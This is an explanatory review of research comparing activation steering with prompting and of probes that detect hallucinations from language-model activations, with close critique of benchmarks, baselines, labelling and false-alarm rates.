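The largest direct comparison in this area is AXBENCH, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. It covers Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. The steered model answers everyday instructions while expressing a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

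score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer marked 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a single mark of 0 makes the whole score 0. Mentioning the bridge in every sentence therefore can't make up for incoherent text.

Prompting scored highest at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference in means. The only activation-based method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning was a new one that trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to reproduce example answers. For detecting concepts, the difference in means and similar methods did best.

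In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that Wu and colleagues underrated sparse autoencoders. Using supervision to help select and label the features, Jørgensen and Hansen came close to the score of LoRA, a fine-tuning method. This raises the ranking of sparse autoencoders, but prompting still leads because fine-tuning also scored below it. In a later comparison on the same two models, Yang and colleagues also found a well-written prompt hard to beat.

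How steering compares with prompting depends on the size of the model. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, asked 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to summarize conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used steering, prompts or both to change the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of the summaries. Steering generally gave stronger control than prompting in small models, and the two were about equal in large ones, which follow instructions better.

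For Llama-3.2-1B, the sentiment of news summaries averaged −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for an optimistic tone raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 with a coefficient of 1 and to 0.79 with a coefficient of 2. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but strong steering made models repeat themselves and invent facts to suit the requested tone, such as positive events that the article never mentioned.

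Combining steering with prompting gave the best balance between control and quality, as long as the steering was moderate. In Gemma-3-12B, steering alone required a coefficient of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point, but steering with a matching prompt required only 0.5. A developer can therefore use a steering vector to reinforce a prompt.

Neither AXBENCH nor the summary experiment measures whether steering makes a model more accurate at a task with right and wrong answers. Prompting might work better than steering for getting a model to mention a bridge, but worse for getting it to predict types correctly. The code experiments that measured accuracy compared steering with prompts that contained two examples or a single comment, so they don't show that steering beats a carefully written prompt.

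### How a comparison can produce an apparent gain

Steering can look better than it is when it is compared with a weak prompt, or when researchers try many coefficients and report the best score. Suppose that steering has no effect and a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.5. A researcher tests ten coefficients on ten questions and reports the highest score. If the ten sets of answers are independent, that score will average about 74%, an apparent gain of 24 points. With 200 questions, it will still average about 55%. In practice, the model gives many of the same answers at neighbouring coefficients, so the inflation is smaller.

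Wu and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the strength on five instructions per concept and scoring it on five others. Five instructions may still lead to a poor choice, but that would lower steering's score rather than inflate it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) goes further. It fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before the test, and compares the result with random vectors of the same length.

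To treat prompting and steering the same way, researchers would try as many prompt wordings as steering coefficients on one set of questions, then score the best wording and the best coefficient on another set. This is especially important for a method like Hsu and colleagues' adaptive steering, which learns from ten example answers that researchers could also put in the prompt.

Testing only questions that a model got wrong can also produce a gain without steering. If a model samples its answers and gets each question right half the time, it will correctly answer about half of its failed questions when asked again. Lucchetti and Guha largely avoid this problem by selecting programs based on the model's most probable answer and including random vectors as a control.

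The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an effect of 9.1 percentage points for steering Qwen2-7B, while random directions had almost no effect. The 9.1 points are the difference between steering towards correct answers (a coefficient of +5) and steering away from them (−5). If the effect is equally strong in both directions, the model steered towards correct answers is only about 4.5 points better than the unsteered one.

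## Detecting hallucinations in text the model reads

The choice of comparison matters as much for detection as for steering. Beaglehole and colleagues claim that a small classifier that reads a model's activations detects hallucinations better than the model itself does when asked, and often better than GPT-4o. In their tests, the model only reads text from a benchmark and doesn't write an answer.

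### From one score per layer to one verdict

The software begins with concept vectors at every layer, found as for steering but with the benchmark's own labels. For a new text, it computes the position of the activation along each vector:

s(ℓ, j) = c(ℓ, j)·h(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the layer and j indexes the vectors at that layer. Steering uses only the top eigenvector of the AGOP, but the detector can use several. Beaglehole and colleagues used two per layer for the HaluEval benchmark and three for FAVA. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so for each HaluEval text the detector reduces one token's activations across all layers from about 131,000 numbers to 64 scores. A final classifier takes the list of scores, z, as input.

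That classifier can be a linear regression, which computes a weighted sum of the scores and flags the text if the sum exceeds a cut-off:

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆₄z₆₄ + b

The model that combines the layers' scores can also be a logistic regression or a second RFM. An RFM can respond to combinations of scores that a weighted sum misses, such as two layers giving conflicting scores.

Beaglehole and colleagues fit the concept vectors on one set of labelled texts and the final classifier on another. A layer's probe may fit its training texts almost perfectly and still do poorly on new ones. If the final classifier were fitted only on scores from those same training texts, it would give such a layer too much weight.

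Combining layers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three layers were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time. Combining real layers helps less because each one builds on the output of the last, so their mistakes overlap. With Gemma-2-9B, using all layers instead of the best single layer raised RFM's accuracy from 89.4% to 91.9% on HaluEval and from 58.3% to 66.4% on FAVA. In *PARALLAX*, an independent comparison of 22 detection methods, a probe using four layers beat the best single layer by only 0.017 in AUROC (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026).

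### What the benchmarks contain

The question-answering part of HaluEval pairs questions with either correct or made-up answers. When Beaglehole and colleagues used a language model as the judge, they gave it one question and one answer and asked whether the answer was factual. They didn't give it a source passage, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

HaluEval also has a "general" part, with longer responses to everyday requests. For this part, Beaglehole and colleagues kept the concept vectors from the question-answering data and refitted only the final classifier.

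FAVA has a broader labelling rule. A passage counts as hallucinated if it contains even one wrong name, wrong relation between two things, sentence that contradicts the evidence, invented entity, opinion presented as fact, or claim that nobody can verify. The judge models received definitions of these errors along with each passage.

HaluEval-Wild contains users' questions but no answers. It sorts the questions into six types, including confused questions, requests for complex reasoning and requests for something a text model can't do, such as working with images. A detector that recognises such a request may help a developer predict hallucinations, but it doesn't detect whether one has occurred.

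### The scores

On HaluEval's questions, where chance accuracy is about 50%, the aggregated RFM detector reached 93.8% with Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and aggregated linear regression reached 92.9%. Llama scored 60.0% when asked directly, and GPT-4o scored 65.2%.

On FAVA, the detector scored 68.4% and GPT-4o scored 66.9%. Beaglehole and colleagues repeatedly split 460 passages into 360 for fitting the final classifier and 100 for testing, so the 1.5-point lead amounts to one or two passages per test, well within the error bars. Llama, when asked directly, caught no hallucinations on FAVA and scored 54.3%.

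The results with Gemma-2-9B show the same contrast between datasets.

| Method | HaluEval questions | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM at each layer, RFM as final classifier | 91.9% | 66.4% | 58.5% |
| RFM at each layer, linear regression as final classifier | 90.2% | 62.6% | 65.9% |
| Linear regression for both | 89.3% | 60.5% | 55.8% |
| Logistic regression for both | 92.4% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
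| RFM, best single layer | 89.4% | 58.3% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B asked directly | 52.7% | 64.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o asked directly | 65.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

*Accuracy of detectors using Gemma-2-9B's activations and of two judge models, from the 2025 version by Beaglehole and colleagues.*

Detecting hallucinations from Gemma's activations beat asking Gemma by 39 points on HaluEval's questions, but by only 2 points on FAVA, where GPT-4o did about as well as the best detector in the table. Anyone who claims that activations contain much more information than a model expresses would therefore need to explain why the extra information almost disappears on FAVA.

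RFM also adds little over simpler methods. On HaluEval, it beat linear regression by 0.9 points with Llama and scored slightly below logistic regression with Gemma, so a linear function of the activations captures nearly all of what the detector picks up in HaluEval's answers. On FAVA, RFM led linear regression by 6 points, but the scores varied by about 4 points between random splits. On HaluEval-Wild, where each test had only 50 questions, a single layer did as well as any combination of layers.

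Later versions of the claim are more general. The abstract of the second version states that predictors built on concept representations monitor misaligned content, including hallucinations, more accurately than models that judge outputs directly. Neither that abstract nor Ham's summary for the publisher of *Science*, *Technique to extract concepts from AI models can help steer and monitor*, gives an accuracy figure. The 2025 figures clearly support the general claim for HaluEval's questions but barely support it, if at all, for FAVA.

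### Trained probes against untrained judges

The detectors had about 4,000 labelled examples from HaluEval and 7,000 from FAVA, while the judges had only a question and, for FAVA, the definitions. Some of the gap must come from the labels, because they can help in several ways unrelated to hidden knowledge.

A judge that answers yes or no applies its own cut-off for how suspicious a text must be, and that cut-off may be badly placed. On HaluEval's questions, Gemma had an accuracy of 52.7% and an F1 of 0.12. If half of the answers were false, these numbers imply that Gemma called about 96% of all the answers factual. It may still have given false answers a slightly lower probability of being factual than true ones. Using the labelled data to pick a cut-off on that probability would show how well Gemma can separate true answers from false ones when its cut-off is as well tuned as the detector's.

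A bad threshold doesn't explain GPT-4o's score, however. Its accuracy of 65.2% and F1 of 0.661 imply that it caught about 68% of the false answers but also flagged about 37% of the correct ones. Changing the threshold wouldn't bring it close to 93.8% unless its probabilities were far more informative than its answers.

Training on labels also lets a classifier learn the benchmark's conventions. In HaluEval-Wild, a question could plausibly be both confused and out of scope. A judge has to guess which category the annotators preferred, but a classifier can learn this from 300 labelled questions.

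A test from the same paper suggests that a trained text classifier can match a detector that reads activations. On ToxicChat, a collection of toxic and harmless user messages, the best activation-based detector had an F1 of 0.754, against 0.544 for GPT-4o. But ToxicChat-T5-Large, an ordinary text classifier designed for that benchmark, scored 0.772, so reading activations had no advantage once the text classifier was trained too. Beaglehole and colleagues report no such classifier for HaluEval or FAVA, so their hallucination results don't separate the benefit of reading activations from the benefit of training on labels.

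The gap between asking a model and reading its activations also shrinks when the question is simple. TruthGen contains short true and false statements, and the model only has to answer "true" or "false". Llama-3.1-8B was right 85.7% of the time when asked, against 88.9% for the best detector using its activations. Llama-3.3-70B scored 89.7% when asked, against 91.1% for its best detector. On these statements, both models' answers contain nearly all the information that the detectors can read. This agrees with earlier work by Liu and colleagues, which *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) cites as finding that confident disagreements between a probe and a model's output are relatively rare.

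A trained probe is still just as useful to someone who has the labels, and it adds little computation because the model already computes the activations as it reads the text. But the evidence for hidden knowledge would be stronger if the probe were compared with the same model after fine-tuning on the same labelled answers, or at least with a few dozen of them in its prompt.

### Wording and length

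ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, so a detector may be responding to their length or style rather than their falsehood. Suppose that 90% of the false answers were longer than five words and 90% of the correct ones were shorter. A rule based only on word count would then be 90% accurate.

GPT-4o also has access to an answer's length, but it hasn't been told that long answers in this collection tend to be false. A trained detector can learn this from the labels. The two explanations, labels and surface cues, therefore reinforce each other and could together produce a very large gap.

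The score is suspiciously high. To recognise a false answer by its content, a detector needs some access to the right answer, or at least to the model's doubt about it. GPT-4o, which has much broader knowledge than Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 65.2% on the same questions. It seems likely that most of the extra 29 points come from the form of the answers, although Llama's activations may mark falsehoods that GPT-4o can't identify.

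Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested for one such cue with a text-only baseline that measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. On four benchmarks, they put both the correct and the false answer into the model's prompt. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across methods and benchmarks of this kind, the baseline's score accounted for 81% of the variation in detection scores.

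They go too far in concluding that a method which only matches the baseline isn't detecting hallucination, because two methods can get the same score from different information. The baseline also has the unusual advantage of seeing the reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", an answer of "Paris" overlaps completely and "Lyon" not at all, so a high score is hardly surprising. The judges in the test by Beaglehole and colleagues saw one answer and no reference. The 0.98 therefore shows that HaluEval can be very easy for a detector with access to both answers, but not that wording alone reveals whether a single answer is hallucinated.

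The baseline also does not measure length. A fairer control for the 93.8% result would be a classifier trained on the same labelled answers using only their words or their length.

Some evidence points the other way. On HaluEval's general part, Gemma's detector reached 85.0% accuracy with concept vectors that came from the question-answering data. Asked directly, Gemma scored 65.6%, no better than a judge that never flags anything. Cues specific to short answers shouldn't carry over to long responses, so the vectors probably capture something broader. But the final classifier had learned from labelled examples of the general part, and it could have given new weight to whatever differences of style the vectors picked up. (GPT-4o is no help as a comparison here. Its listed accuracy, F1 and error margins are identical to those for the question-answering part, which is probably a copying error.)

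The results on two other benchmarks, HaluBench and RAGTruth, are harder to attribute to word overlap, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu's word-overlap baseline did no better than chance on either. HaluBench contains questions and answers from several fields. RAGTruth contains responses that a model wrote using retrieved passages, and experts marked the unsupported ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call the responses in both benchmarks "live-generated", but an expert's label applies only to the response that the expert read, so a newer model tested on RAGTruth is again reading text it didn't write.

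On HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled activations reached an AUROC of about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across 12 models. Methods that used no labels stayed near chance. These results are better evidence than those from HaluEval that activations can help detect hallucinations in supplied text, although a trained probe could still use other cues. For example, if answers in one field were wrong more often than in another, a probe could beat chance just by recognising the field.

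On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance, possibly because a true response still counts as a hallucination there if the passages don't support it. A general signal for false statements wouldn't help with such cases. Detecting them requires comparing the response with its source, and the activations these methods read may not contain the result of that comparison.

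Some detectors score higher on RAGTruth, but their scores may be poor evidence that they detect hallucinations well. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and Brzozowski (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that a leading detector's performance on RAGTruth came largely from a spurious correlation in the data. When they controlled for it, the detector did no better than an ordinary linear probe. All the methods they analysed performed close to random on data unlike their training data. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector trained on HaluEval will work on customer emails or legal summaries, and would need to test it on labelled examples of those texts.

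### False alarms when hallucinations are rare

Even a detector that kept its 93.8% accuracy in practice would raise many false alarms. Half of the answers in a balanced benchmark are false, but in everyday use the share may be much smaller. Suppose that it is 5%, and that the detector catches 93.8% of hallucinated answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 93.8% of sound ones (its specificity). The share of alarms that are right is

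P(hallucinated | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.938) / (0.05 × 0.938 + 0.95 × 0.062) ≈ 0.44

Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are hallucinated, and the detector catches 469 of them. It also flags 589 (6.2%) of the other 9,500 answers, so only 44% of its 1,058 alarms are correct. On a balanced benchmark, 93.8% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

If the detector's sensitivity and specificity both equaled its 68.4% accuracy on FAVA, it would catch 342 hallucinations but also flag about 3,000 sound answers, so only about one in ten flagged answers would contain a hallucination.

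AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. For 90% of its alarms to be right while it still catches 469 hallucinations, the detector can raise only about 52 false alarms among the 9,500 sound answers. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 6.2% to about 0.55%. Raising the cut-off lowers this rate, but the detector then misses more hallucinations.

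How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged answers. Blocking them all would remove more good answers than bad ones. Sending them to a slower, more reliable check makes more sense, since only about 11% of all answers would need it. About 0.35% of the unflagged answers would still be hallucinated, compared with 5% of all answers.

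## Detecting hallucinations in the model's own answers

Researchers can plant errors in a passage to test whether a model's activations reflect mistakes in someone else's text. To test whether a model also represents mistakes it makes but doesn't mention, researchers have to let it answer questions, check the answers, and look for signs of the wrong ones in the activations it produced while answering.

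### How the test works

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with and without instruction tuning, on ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics and film reviews. The models generated free-form answers, always using the most probable next token. For most datasets, a simple rule labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Orgad and colleagues count every error as a hallucination, including miscalculations, but exclude refusals. They trained linear probes on activations from some of the labelled answers and tested the probes on others.

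Orgad and colleagues' main finding is that probes work best when they read the "exact answer tokens", the ones whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct. If a model is asked for the capital of Connecticut and replies, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", before continuing for several sentences, the exact answer is "Hartford". In practice, another language model picks out these tokens. Earlier studies usually read the last token of the response or of the question. The probes' AUROC was high right after the question, fell as the response began, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again less strongly near the end.

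The researchers compared the probes with two signals that need no training. The first is token probability, measured by the lowest raw score (logit) the model gave to any token of its answer. The second is stated confidence, or P(True). To measure it, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability of the reply "True".

| Signal | Trivia: Mistral | Trivia: Llama | WinoBias: Mistral | WinoBias: Llama | Maths: Mistral | Maths: Llama |
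|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

*AUROC for detecting errors by the instruction-tuned models, from Orgad and colleagues. WinoBias tests whether stereotypes about occupations mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to.*

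On trivia, the probe at the exact answer beat the token score by 0.10 with Mistral but by 0.04 with Llama, so Llama's output probabilities already contained most of the information the probe could extract. The large gaps were on WinoBias, where the untrained signals performed close to chance.

### Long answers and agreement between samples

A long response can mix true and false statements, so a single label isn't much use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instead label each entity, such as a name, date or citation. Their probe scores each token as the model writes it, using activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" the error may be only in the last digits.

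Besides token probabilities, they compared the probes with semantic entropy, which measures agreement between samples. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the groups. If all ten answers name Hartford, H is 0. If five name Hartford, three New Haven and two Boston, H is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing.

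| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: best untrained signal | Llama-3.1-8B: linear probe | Llama-3.1-8B: LoRA probe | Llama-3.3-70B: best untrained signal | Llama-3.3-70B: linear probe | Llama-3.3-70B: LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
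| MATH (mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

*AUROC from Obeso and colleagues. The untrained signals are perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy.*

The linear probe is a better test than the LoRA probe of what a model already represents. Training a LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model, which change the activations the probe reads.

The linear probe's lead was largest on long answers, at 0.09 to 0.23, probably because a low-probability token is weak evidence of a hallucination there. A model listing famous chemists could correctly start with any of a dozen names, so each would have a low probability. On short trivia answers from the 8B model, where usually only one name is right, token entropy did slightly better than the linear probe.

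Even the LoRA probes aren't reliable enough for many uses. In long answers, they catch about 70% of hallucinated entities at a cut-off that falsely flags 10% of supported ones.

### Who decides that an answer is wrong

All these scores depend on the labels. Many studies label an answer with ROUGE-L, a measure of the words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference is one word and the response contains it among n words, the precision is 1/n and the recall is 1, which gives

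ROUGE-L F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

A common rule is to count any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" is correct, but it has six words and scores 0.29, so it counts as a hallucination. A detector that just flags long answers will therefore appear to work well.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much this matters for detectors that use no labelled training data. On questions from Google searches, perplexity detected Mistral-7B's hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.85 under ROUGE labels but only 0.58 when GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy barely changed, so bad labels don't inflate every result.

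Three people also labelled 200 of the answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini marked. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so these figures don't reflect their usual error rates, but they do show that GPT-4o mini is more reliable when the two disagree.

Length remained informative with the better labels because wrong answers really did tend to be longer. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, against 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A trained probe could also learn to use length. A probe at the exact answer token is less exposed to this problem because text after the answer can't affect that activation.

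Labels based on web searches introduce other errors. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look up and label each entity, and a human annotator agreed with its label in 84% of 50 cases. They also planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Label errors at those rates would limit how well any detector could score. Let a be the share of entities labelled as hallucinated that really are, and b the share of entities labelled as supported that are really hallucinated. If the label errors are random, a perfect detector of hallucinations would have

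AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2

If half of all entities are hallucinated, a is 0.84 and b is 0.19, so a perfect detector would score 0.82. With any other proportion of hallucinations, its score would be at most slightly higher. Yet the probes scored 0.85 to 0.91 on long answers. Either Claude's labels are more accurate on real responses than on planted errors, or the probes have learned to predict some of Claude's mistakes. The second explanation is plausible because the labelling rule counts an entity as hallucinated if Claude cannot find enough information about it. A probe that responds to obscure names would match those labels even when the names are real.

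Hallucination detectors seem to need labelled training examples. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in an idealised setting, that reliable detection is possible when the training examples include statements labelled as wrong. With correct examples alone, the problem is equivalent to identifying a language from samples, which is known to be very hard. This agrees with the tests by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, in which only probes trained on labels consistently beat chance.

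### Hard questions and unfamiliar names

Even with good labels, a probe could succeed because the activations represent whether the answer is true or how uncertain the model is about it, or because the probe has learned which questions the model tends to get wrong.

A hallucination detector can get a high AUROC just by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly in one half of a dataset and 10% in the other. A detector that only identifies the harder half would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though it couldn't tell a right answer to a hard question from a wrong one.

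Results from the probes at the end of the question suggest that this accounts for much of the signal. These probes use activations from before the model writes any of its answer, yet their AUROC was 0.76 and 0.77 on trivia and at least 0.80 on WinoBias. Many WinoBias sentences contradict a stereotype, and a model that follows stereotypes will get those wrong. A probe could predict these errors by recognising such sentences, without any sign in the activations that the model has made a mistake. But the software always picks the most probable token, so the question already determines the answer. The activation at the end of the question may therefore contain some information about the coming answer as well as the difficulty of the question.

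Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, identified one thing that such an early probe might be reading. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. An entity was "known" if a model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They then examined the features of sparse autoencoders at the last token of each name, and scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other:

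separation = share of known entities with the feature active − share of unknown entities with it active

To find features that mark unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. To find features that work across entity types, they ranked each feature by its lowest score on any entity type. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers, and they found similar ones in Llama-3.1-8B.

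The known-entity and unknown-entity features influence whether the model answers. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Random features served as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

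Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact about an entity, attention steps in later layers normally copy the entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced these steps' attention to the name, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it.

Some evidence also suggests that the model doesn't express this information in words. When asked "Are you sure you know" an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. The model may just have a general bias towards "Yes" and still lean further that way for entities it knows.

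However, a model can recognise a player's name and still get a fact such as their birthplace wrong. To look for signs of such errors, Ferrando and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers from a chat version of Gemma, leaving out refusals. In the activations just before the answer, they found a feature that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". Since the model hadn't answered yet, the feature looks more like a sign of missing information than of a false answer.

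### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, rule out question difficulty by comparing only answers to the same question. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. A judge model compared each answer with the reference, and the researchers added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it. For any method S that scores answers, they define knowledge of a fact as

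K = (pairs in which S scores the right answer above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

A score that depends only on the question gives all answers to a question the same value, so its K is 0. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses the model's activations has a higher K than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost 0. The candidates included two right and four wrong answers, which make eight right-wrong pairs. The output probability ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 3/8. P(True) ranked five correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

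The example also shows why good ranking doesn't guarantee good error detection. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first with a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" second with 0.080. A detector that rejected every answer scoring below 0.5 would reject both. To flag errors, a probe needs scores that are comparable between questions, which K doesn't measure.

In all 12 combinations of three models and four question types, the probe had a higher average K than output probability, length-adjusted output probability, and P(True). Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best of these three. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B, mainly because P(True) worked better with Llama. Asking a model to check an answer can therefore reveal some of the information it doesn't express when answering.

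For 56% of the questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts. In about one in six of those cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe still scored the reference answer above every wrong one. This is the most direct evidence that a model can have the right fact and fail to give it. In the other cases, the model may not have had the fact.

The definition compares the probe with every method that uses only the output, but the study could test only three. None of these was trained for the task, whereas the probe learned from about 2,000 questions of the same four types, so some of its lead may again come from the labels. Its training examples paired a correct answer that the model considered most likely with a wrong answer sampled at random, so the probe could have done well in training by preferring likely answers. But in the test it beat the output probability, which measures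 how likely the model considers an answer, so it probably detects something about the link between a bus and its manufacturer.

Orgad and colleagues found something similar when they used their probe to choose among 30 answers to each question. The probe helped most when the model showed no clear preference for the right answer. An ability to recognise hard questions could not explain this result on its own.

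### Transfer to other tasks and other models

If activations contain a general signal of truth, a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in mathematics or in judging film reviews. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes usually did no better than the lowest token score in the exact answer, which needs no training, although most of their scores with Mistral-7B-instruct were above 0.5, which alone would suggest that they transferred.

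The scoring was also generous. Orgad and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, so a probe that scored 0.40 on a new dataset counted as 0.60. They did this to include signals that reverse between datasets, but someone using a probe on a new task won't know in advance whether to reverse it.

The probes did transfer between some related tasks, such as from one set of factual questions to another or from one common-sense task to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" representations of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

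The pattern is consistent with the probes detecting both general uncertainty, which the output probabilities also reflect, and information specific to each kind of task. It is evidence against these probes having found a universal signal of truth. They could have missed such a signal, though, because a probe trained on one dataset relies on whatever works best there, including cues that don't exist in other datasets. Training on many datasets at once would make those dataset-specific cues less useful.

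Obeso and colleagues saw better transfer. On short answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers trailed those trained on long ones by about 0.10. Probes trained to detect false entities also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.85 for the 8B model's linear probe. Semantic entropy did equally well there, so this result, too, could come from uncertainty. Length may also have helped, because each solution received the score of its highest-scoring token. If each token of a correct solution independently had a 1% chance of a high score, a 100-token solution would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a 300-token solution a 95% chance. If wrong solutions tended to be longer, they would then tend to score higher regardless of their content.

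They also trained LoRA probes on five models and tested each one on responses written by the other four. The AUROC was usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own responses. Most of the signal was therefore available to a different model reading the text, so it can't depend much on traces of how the first model arrived at its answer.

The reading model may instead be reacting to names and claims that it doesn't recognise. This would explain why all the probes did worse on text from larger models, which may contain true facts that a smaller reader has never learned. Probes on larger models also did better, though this could be partly because they had more trainable parameters. If the probes do detect unfamiliar content, detecting hallucinations in a model's own answers is more like detecting them in supplied text than it first appears.

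### Confident errors

A signal that a subject is unfamiliar can't reveal an error about a familiar one. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in the text a language model is trained on, and that association can lead the model to say, correctly, that he worked in Chicago or, wrongly, that he was born there (he was born in Honolulu). Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's activations mainly show whether it is drawing on such associations, not whether the result is true.

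In one study, researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete about 12,300 factual statements and divided the wrong answers into two groups. For each statement, they blocked attention from carrying information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, and measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an "associated" hallucination. If it was smaller, they called it "unassociated", meaning the answer had little to do with the subject. They then tested how well different signals could distinguish each group from correct answers.

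| Signal | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

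*AUROC for telling wrong answers from correct ones, from Cheang and colleagues. Popularity is the average number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.*

The subject's popularity contains no information about the answer, yet it detected Llama's unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes did. A probe's high score on these errors is therefore little evidence that it detects falsehood. The probe may only detect that the model's training data included little about the subject.

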